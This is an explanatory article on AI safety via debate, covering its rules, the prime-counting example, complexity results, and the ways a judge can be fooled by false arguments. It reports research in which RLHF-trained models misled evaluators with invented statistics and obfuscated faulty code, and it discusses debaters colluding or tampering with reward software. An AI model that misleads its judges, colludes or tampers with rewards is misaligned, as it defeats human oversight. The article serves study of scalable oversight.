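# Can a debate judge be fooled by persuasive but false arguments, and can debate protocols make lies detectable?

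## How does a debate between two AI systems work, and why might the honest side win?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The verdict can serve as the answer to the question and as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

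Debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. If a debater can win by misleading the judge, training on the judge's verdicts teaches it to mislead.

### The problem that debate addresses

Developers already train AI models on human judgment by having people compare a model's outputs and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works well for tasks that are hard to do but easy to judge. For example, most people can recognize when a simulated robot does a backflip, even though few could program it to do one.

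The arrangement fails on harder tasks, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to decide whether the alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard. Someone would then have to criticise the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues extend this process into a debate, in which two systems make arguments and attack each other's arguments until the person knows enough to decide.

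*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, and one might be to calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output directly, but a rival system with an incentive to find fault could go through the agent's work and direct the expert to the one step that matters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post about the original paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

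### The rules

The game of 2018 has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which is what game theorists mean by a zero-sum game.

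A human judge also needs to know what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Under these rules, both debaters choose their own answers, so two debaters who know the truth may both state it and compete over who explains it better. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving the correct one to one debater (the honest debater) and an incorrect one to the other (the dishonest debater), so that they can count how often honesty wins. Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest debater beats every possible liar under these conditions, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained until it played optimally would become honest.

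Once training is over, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and ask for an answer, because the threat of a debate has already shaped how the system answers. This avoids needing an opponent and a judge for every question.

To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert, with no opponent. The experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, where the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, so training rewards whatever sounds true. Ordinary use of an AI model often has the same form, with a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM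 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

### Self-play and equilibrium

The debaters are supposed to develop their skill through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results. Programs reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. Go also shows why a weak judge might be enough. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by a champion program is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for a countermove, ask the first for a reply, and continue to the end of the game, when judging requires only knowing the rules and counting the score.

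Self-play should lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build their formal model of debate on a known property of two-player zero-sum games, that a given player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Each answer therefore has a well-defined value when both sides argue as well as possible. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play produces only correct answers.

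*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the case for training by debate formally. A set of debate rules defines a zero-sum game for every question, and if the rules are sound, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff. Training that maximizes payoff should then lead to correct answers.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged. The guarantee doesn't cover debaters that are still in training, or off-the-shelf models merely told to argue. OpenAI also conceded from the start that self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but that there was no theoretical guarantee it would reach optimal play in debate.

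### One line through a tree of arguments

Suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind.

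The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor reason to end the debate. In the example, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's first move because they had forgotten about passports. After Alice's reply, they might have been sure of Alaska because they had never heard of the expedited service.

The debate leaves out many possible points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no foreign travel. These all belong to a tree of possible debates, in which every statement branches into all the possible replies to it. With ten possible statements at each turn, a debate of six statements is one path among a million, and the judge reads only that path. Irving and colleagues argue that it can stand in for the rest because each debater chose the branch that served it best at every turn. If Alice had a better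 way of defending Alaska, she would have used it. By the same logic, Alice must lose if she says at her second turn, "Wait, no… Hawaii!", because she has admitted that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This would be a silly rule between people trying to learn from each other, but the argument concerns debaters who already use the best arguments available.

A single path is therefore evidence only to the extent that both players are strong. An amateur watching two professionals play Go can infer from the result who is probably better, but would learn almost nothing about which side had the better chances by watching two beginners play from the same position.

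The debaters also search for the best answer on the judge's behalf. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best one in the world. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge compares the two without seeing the full list. If Alice doesn't name the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe choice is the best one.

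### The central claim

The argument that the honest side will win depends on a condition stated by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The honest debater might win because it has to find only one attack that works, while the dishonest debater has to find a false position that survives every attack its opponent can make within the length of the debate. An attack works only if the judge accepts it, so a correct refutation that the judge cannot follow does not count. Michael and colleagues write that, in training, a debater learns not to make claims that its opponent can convincingly refute in the eyes of the judge, because it cannot get away with them.

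If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that three further things will be true, though none follows automatically from it. First, at every equilibrium, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium, or come close, and stay there. Third, the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so developers would have little reason to avoid the method.

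### A worked example: counting primes

One can prove the central claim in a particular setting. Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the primes up to some large limit. With a limit of 16, the example is small enough to follow by hand.

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims that there are seven. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check the whole range. The rules require Alice to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob then says which half's count is false, and Alice must split that count the same way. They repeat this until a single number is left.

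| Split | Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15, claimed 7 | 0–7: 4 primes; 8–15: 3 primes | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15, claimed 3 | 8–11: 1 prime; 12–15: 2 primes | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15, claimed 2 | 12–13: 1 prime; 14–15: 1 prime | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15, claimed 1 | 14: not prime; 15: prime | neither is prime | 15 |

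After four splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

Alice would still have lost if she had split her total differently. At each split, her two numbers must add up to the number she gave before, and the judge can check that sum. If the total is wrong but the parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong. Alice could have chosen to put the error elsewhere, by claiming five primes below 8 or by counting 9 as a prime, but Bob would have challenged whichever part contained it.

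Now suppose Alice tells the truth and claims six. She splits this into four and two, both correct. Whichever half Bob attacks, Alice can split it correctly again, and the debate ends with a true statement about a single number, so Bob cannot win. Li and colleagues use the standard terms for the two guarantees such rules should give. Completeness means that if the original claim is correct, Alice can win by honest play whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win by honest play whatever Alice does. Together they make honesty a dominant strategy, which a player can follow without guessing what the opponent will do.

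The method is useful when the range is large. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the debate takes n splits. With n = 100, the range contains about 10^30 numbers, but the judge does only a hundred additions and one primality test.

The judge has little work to do because the debaters do an enormous amount. Bob needs the true counts to know which half is false. If he cannot work them out, he has to guess. In the debate above, exactly one half is false at every split, so he would have to guess right four times in a row, a 1 in 16 chance. If he picks a true half even once, Alice can defend it honestly from there on and win with a false total. For n = 100, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2^100, and counting the primes exactly takes somewhat more than 2^50 steps by the method that Irving and colleagues cite as the best known.

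The outcome also depends on what kind of statement the rules permit. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game, the feature debate, in which the world is a long list of facts and a debater's only move is to reveal one of them to the judge. A debate of N rounds promotes truth when the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal them all without help. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the debate can fail to promote truth. In one of their examples, the answer to a question is yes only if all K facts are true. An honest debater has to reveal all K facts to prove that the answer is yes, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

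The same question would be easy if the debaters could make claims about many facts at once, as Alice does about a range of numbers. The honest debater would say that all K facts are true and challenge the opponent to name a false one, and the judge would check that one. Kovařík and Carey consider high-level claims, and the commitments they create, critical to the success of debate.

### The theorem

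The prime example is an instance of a general result that uses three concepts from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, even when the grid is so large that filling it in may take very long. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of P and NP and, as far as anyone knows, much more, because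 a computer with polynomial memory can run for an exponential number of steps.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. One debater, Alice, wants H to output yes, and the other, Bob, wants it to output no. The kinds of questions H can settle depend on the number of statements. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

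| Statements | Formula | Class of questions | Corresponding kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | one agent learning from reward |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | games of two rounds |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

With no statements, the judge answers alone. With one, Alice supplies a proof and the judge checks it. With two, Bob can reply, and the class of problems the debate can decide is Σ₂P, one level above NP in a hierarchy contained in PSPACE. The last formula is true if Alice has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on, with the judge saying yes at the end. This means that Alice has a winning strategy. If the formula is false, Bob has a winning strategy because he can answer every opening by Alice with a reply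 that keeps him on course to win.

According to the theorem, optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements can solve any problem in PSPACE, provided a suitable polynomial-time judge is chosen for that problem. The proof takes two lines because textbooks already show that any PSPACE question can be written in the form of that last formula. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers who convince a polynomial-time verifier to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and others.

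Debate can let a judge supervise a computation exponentially longer than any the judge could run. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate the result of a computation that uses little memory but runs for 2^m steps. Alice states the result and the memory's contents at the halfway point. If her result is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states the memory's contents at the middle of that half, and the process repeats. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out to see who is right.

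Later work has reduced the judge's share further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read. They found that, for problems debate can decide efficiently, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. One of their constructions uses a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's name, its value and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2^20). The transcript itself is still very long, so the protocol reduces only the judge's work.

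The theorem may not carry over to debates in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method. The limit could instead be how capable the debaters are and how well developers can train them.

### What the argument takes for granted

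The proof holds in a world with several convenient features. A real debate may lack any of them.

One assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false, no matter how long it would take to find out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this "of course unrealistic". If the debaters' computing power is limited, Alice may be able to make a false argument whose flaw nobody can find.

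The debaters must also be about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways that he cannot refute, even though a refutation exists. Self-play largely solves this, since the same model plays both sides, but it doesn't remove the advantage of speaking first or last. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could make their statements simultaneously or debate twice with the order reversed, or that the judge could give one side a head start, as Go players do for White. According to Kovařík and Carey, if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' payoffs by much, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

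A debater has to lose if the opponent exposes even one flaw. In the prime game, Alice was right about fifteen of the sixteen numbers and lost because she was wrong about the last. This rule lets the judge follow one short path through the tree, whereas a judge who weighed all of Alice's points would have to read the whole tree. Competitive debating among people instead penalises a speaker who leaves any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that human judges may find their rule unnatural. If Bob makes one stirring point and one dull point, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may go on believing the stirring one. They suggest telling judges explicitly how to treat such cases. For arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece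 only for being overstated.

An argument can also be false without any individual step being false. If a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose random events that are each plausible but wildly improbable together. Suppose Alice reports that a thousand tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. Bob can point to any toss, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it. In this case Bob could object to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a telltale sign always exists, and they left the design of a natural debate for random processes as an open problem.

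The two debaters' rewards must be strictly opposed. Many people find this the least comfortable part of the proposal, because training two systems to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but concluded that this makes matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a computer could apply, or there would be no need for the debate. In practice the judge would reward both debaters for *seeming* honest, and the easiest way for them to do that is to agree.

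Rewarding both debaters for agreeing removes Bob's incentive to expose a false answer from Alice. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the judge accepts Bob's refutation with probability p. Exposing Alice then scores 2p − 1 on average. Under the original rules, if Bob repeats her answer instead, the judge has to choose between two identical answers. If Bob wins half of those contests, repeating her answer scores 0 on average, so he does better to expose her whenever p is greater than 1/2. But if both debaters score 1 whenever they agree, repeating her answer always scores 1, which is more than 2p − 1 unless the judge never errs. Alice can therefore count on Bob to keep quiet, and the two can settle on any consistent story, true or not.

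A debater could get the same result by breaking into the software that hands out the rewards and making both sides win forever. Irving and colleagues again rely on the opponent as the defence, since it can win by reporting the attempt. But this defence depends on the opponent still wanting to win the ordinary way.

Finally, the judge can in theory be slow and ignorant, but must be right about the small step left to check at the end. Irving and colleagues try to show how little knowledge this might take with a debate over a mathematical proof of several thousand pages. One debater, Alice, says that the proof is wrong and must name the first mistake, so that she cannot switch to a new objection each time one fails. The dispute narrows to a single inference, which may still involve terms the judge does not know. Suppose both debaters accept that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful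 functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

Some disputes can't be reduced to a step the judge can check before the debate ends. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who says so and can defend that claim. On the holiday question, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If the judge rewarded such arguments too readily, debate would be useless, because a debater could claim uncertainty on every question. It is also a bad sign if the judge's opinion still swings with each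 new statement at the end, but experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's view after every turn.

Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity becomes the practical limit. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold. Their first worry is a judge who already believes the false statement Alice opens with.

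## Which weaknesses of the judge can a false argument exploit?

A false argument can win a debate in at least four ways. The judge may already believe its conclusion. The judge may be swayed by its length, confident tone or position at the end of the debate. The argument may consist of true statements chosen to mislead. Or the judge may be unable to follow it well enough to find the error. But the opponent can reply, so a weakness in the judge helps a dishonest debater only when even the best reply would not correct the judge's mistake.

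### A judge who already believes the falsehood

Belief bias is the tendency to evaluate an argument by what one already believes instead of by whether its conclusion follows. In the prime-counting game, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting one false belief, even if the judge is right about every other number. Suppose the judge is sure that 91 is prime, which is an easy mistake because 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice claims 32 and, at every split, assigns the extra one to the half that contains 91. Bob correctly challenges that half each time. After seven splits they reach 91 itself, the judge agrees that it is prime, and Alice wins.

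If the rules let Bob speak freely, he could point out that 7 × 13 = 91 and win. Other false beliefs can't be disproved so briefly. Irving and colleagues worry about refutations that rely on premises both debaters accept but the judge does not. Suppose Bob cites a court record that the judge distrusts. Alice may know the record is genuine, but she gains nothing by saying so, and Bob has to spend his remaining statements defending it.

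Strong debaters would probably also try to influence the judge's belief bias. Irving and colleagues think this would help honesty if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt it otherwise.

### Length, confidence and the last word

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Suppose two debaters disagree about when a bridge opened. One writes that it "unquestionably" opened in 1932, and the other writes that the evidence points to 1934. A judge might prefer the first answer for its tone, even though the tone isn't evidence of when the bridge opened.

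An opponent can match a confident tone or a long answer, and self-play would presumably teach both debaters to do so, but only one debater can speak last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured how much speaking last helps. Four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 subjective questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater made three statements of about 200 words. In one version, both debaters wrote their statements for each round simultaneously. In the other, they took turns, so the second debater could answer the first within the same round, and nobody could answer the second debater's final statement.

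A judge can favor whichever debater speaks last. Each pair of models held 290 turn-based debates, with each model going second in half of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145, but in five of the six pairings it won far more often than chance would explain. A liar can therefore gain an advantage just by speaking last. Simultaneous statements remove this advantage, though Irving and colleagues warn that they may make the game noisier or harder to learn.

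### True statements that mislead

A debater can mislead the judge without saying anything false. Suppose one debater argues that a drug works and accurately cites two trials that found a benefit, but leaves out nine that found none. In this case, the opponent can easily reply by citing the other nine.

A false argument is harder to rebut when its pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose five newspapers report that a factory polluted a river, and each independent report should triple the odds that it did. A judge who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243. If all five newspapers copied one press release, the correct factor is 3, and the opposing debater can expose the error if he knows about the press release. But if the newspapers also did some reporting of their own, the correct factor lies somewhere between 3 and 243, and the debater may have no simple way to show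 the judge what it is.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about delegating AI safety research to AI agents, warns that people could combine even correct research into overconfident safety assessments. It adds that debate may not prevent this, because existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

### Arguments the judge cannot follow

Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that people would approve. After training, its incorrect programs had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, which are short named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. Evaluators struggled to trace the logic and relied on a few tests of their own instead. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%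 of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easy to find.

In a debate, the opponent could look for an input on which the program fails and show it to the judge, who would only have to run the program once. Many arguments can't be tested this way. Irving and colleagues point to reasoning that relies on methods the judge doesn't know, such as the rules for combining probabilities. Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The dishonest debater says the patient is 99% likely to be ill. The correct figure is about 9%, because 1,000 tests produce about one true positive and ten false ones. If the judge doesn't accept this calculation, the honest debater first has to convince them that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues think this might be impossible with more advanced methods.

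A debate can also be too long for a judge to follow as a whole, even if the judge understands each step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, a judge who checks only these short stretches can still decide every problem in PSPACE, but Irving's team suspects that people who judge this way would make more mistakes.

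In these cases, the honest debater knows what is wrong with the argument but cannot get the judge to understand it. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem, because neither debater can locate the flaw.

### Random and systematic errors

Judges also make random mistakes, for example because they are tired, and developers can correct for these by asking several judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of eleven judges is right 92% of the time. But if the judges share the same false beliefs, so that they are all right about the same 70% of questions and wrong about the rest, a panel is no better than a single judge. Voting makes the verdict worse on a question where an argument misleads most judges.

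| Number of judges | Independent errors, each judge right 70% of the time | All judges wrong on the same 30% of questions | One question on which each judge has a 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% | 8% |

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describe the same difference in terms of complexity theory. They model debate as a checking procedure, M, that consults a human, H. In a simplified version, M asks H the small questions at the ends of a tree of arguments, and H gives each possible answer with some probability. M can repeat a question until the noise averages out, but this only identifies H's most likely answer, so it doesn't help when that answer is wrong. Hilton and Irving therefore treat robustness to systematic error as a separate requirement, and discuss how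 a stronger protocol might partly meet it. A simple example is the rule change that lets Bob name the factors of 91.

Training makes shared errors more dangerous because a debater can learn which arguments trigger a mistake that most judges make, whereas it cannot plan around a random one. Irving and colleagues saw a small version of this with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier confused many different pairs of digits when it was given randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit, but when a dishonest debater chose some of the pixels, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that optimisation will similarly concentrate mistakes in AI agents' research where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

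### Arguing for what one believes

Most debate experiments count a debater as lying when it defends an answer the experimenters know is wrong. Carro and colleagues object that a debater who believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one. They therefore tested whether models argue better for what they believe.

The experimenters used questions with no agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They began with 300, asked each model every question five times, and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. In the debates, each model argued both for and against its beliefs.

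All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, as measured by Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score. The pattern was the same in consultancy, where no opponent replied. Carro and colleagues conclude that these results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own beliefs could also explain the result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of which models were arguing. Most people would agree on the answer to some of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the judge and the debaters all believed the trainer shouldn't, a model arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's, and would win more often even if believing its position didn't improve its arguments. Having both models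 argue both sides makes the comparison between them fair, but does not remove this effect.

Even if sincerity does help, it favours the truth only when the debaters' beliefs are true.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The models often abandoned their own view for the judge's supposed one, but rarely did so without the description. This matters when both debaters choose their answers, because a debater gains by exposing a false answer only if the judge is likely to accept the refutation. If the judge firmly believes the falsehood, both debaters may do better to defend it.

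However, when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare single arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence. They suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as research on people indicates, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

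If the finding holds, developers who tell judges to reward clear and well-supported arguments could give insincere debaters an advantage. But the comparison with the debate results is weak, because the judge was a different model and was shown isolated arguments instead of whole debates. The experiments also cannot measure judge accuracy, since the questions had no correct answers, and none of the models had trained for debate.

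### Persuasion without truth

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on human approval, could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Asking people about every output is expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict what people would approve and use its scores as the reward.

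In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

RLHF raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but barely changed how often the model was correct. On the reading questions, with a reward designed for that task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the share of wrong ones accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

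Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their causal fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model also selected misleading fragments of the passage, which caused trouble even for evaluators who checked them against the text.

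The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become careless. Their error rates rose in 71% to 90% of cases across the three training setups, which suggests a shared weakness that a majority vote would not have fixed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

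The models in that experiment are now old and were small even then. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to a charity.

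Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know what explains it. A confident tone does not seem to be the reason, because the AI models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

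Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI models' effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but that would not help a judge who gives a verdict as soon as the debate ends.

These experiments show what may convince a judge, but not that a liar would win a debate, because nobody argued against the persuader. An opponent could have told Wen and colleagues' evaluators that the statistics were invented. Self-play would also give both debaters the same persuasive skill, so the outcome would depend on whether the judge still believed a falsehood after hearing an equally skilled rebuttal. The British policy proposals were matters of opinion, so persuading someone to support one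 does not mean deceiving them.

Equally skilled debaters may still have unequal chances if a false claim takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose each debater has 300 words, a false claim takes 10 words and a refutation takes 30. The dishonest debater can make 30 claims, and the honest debater can refute only 10 of them. If a single exposed flaw loses the debate, one refutation is enough. But if the judge counts unanswered claims, the dishonest debater has 20 in their favor.

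### Remedies

Irving and colleagues suggest keeping statements short because they doubt that a single short sentence could manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. If manipulation takes several statements, the opponent has time to point it out. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for limiting length. Their AI models normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and outperformed debaters with about eight hours of coaching by 4.1 points. When the researchers slowed the models to human speed and limited them to about 55 words per message, this advantage disappeared.

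The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Even with these limits, the models were as persuasive as expert humans. The limits presumably make true arguments less persuasive as well as false ones, and in a debate they could leave the honest side without room for a necessary explanation.

**Several judges.** Voting removes random errors, as the calculation above shows, but a panel needs members who make different mistakes. Asking the same AI model eleven times does little to correct the mistakes it makes every time. Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared training data and methods may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

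**Choosing better judges.** Irving and colleagues propose giving more weight to people who judge well. They cite a 1997 study in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and a 1999 study in which people who could think of alternative versions of an argument's premises showed less of this bias. Developers could also identify good judges by how often they agree with the majority, but unlike independent tests, this method penalises people who reject a false belief that the majority shares.

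**Instructions and training.** According to research cited by Irving and colleagues, people can score higher on science tests when asked what they know instead of what they believe. The cited studies disagree about whether time pressure affects belief bias. Irving and colleagues also suggest that teaching or practice might improve judges, but give no evidence that this works for debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments with people can settle such questions about human reasoning and bias.

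A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we trust the judge*, proposes building models of people's cognitive biases into the adversarial training of debaters. It also suggests using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones from their tendency to call claims true. Two judges who accept the same number of false claims may need different help, since one may be unable to see the flaws and the other may be too trusting. The post reports no experimental results.

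If developers know which questions people judge badly, they can avoid relying on debate for those questions. Irving and colleagues consider an honest admission of ignorance acceptable, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous. However, it is difficult to find the errors in judgment that nobody has noticed yet.

**Penalties for exposed deception.** Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to punish a debater whose opponent reveals a misleading statement, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. They did not test this. Suppose a debater has a 50% chance of winning honestly, and a misleading statement raises this to 60% unless the judge accepts that it was misleading, in which case the debater loses. Misleading the judge then improves the debater's chances only if the judge accepts this less than one time in six. The penalty could therefore deter deception even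 if most of it goes unpunished. But it also gives a dishonest debater a reason to make false accusations, and a judge who cannot tell these from true ones may punish the honest side.

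## Can revealing a few pixels catch a liar?

If Alice says a coin came up heads and Bob says tails, then however long they argue, the judge cannot tell who is right until somebody shows the coin. Irving and colleagues therefore let debaters reveal parts of the material they are arguing about. A debater chooses which part to show but cannot alter it, so a reveal cannot be a lie.

The rule suits material that is too large for a judge to examine in full. Irving and colleagues mention a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky and the whole internet. A debater would show the judge a small region of the photograph, or a passage from one web page. Similarly, if Bob gives a long answer, such as a 100-page report with a harmful recommendation on page 70, Alice can show the judge only that page.

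Letting debaters reveal evidence also made it possible to test debate in 2018, when AI systems were worse than people at most tasks. The experimenters couldn't give the debaters better judgment than the judge, so they gave them a source that the judge couldn't see. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the sort of judge this setup might help, one who can check facts but doesn't know where to look.

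### The cat-or-dog game

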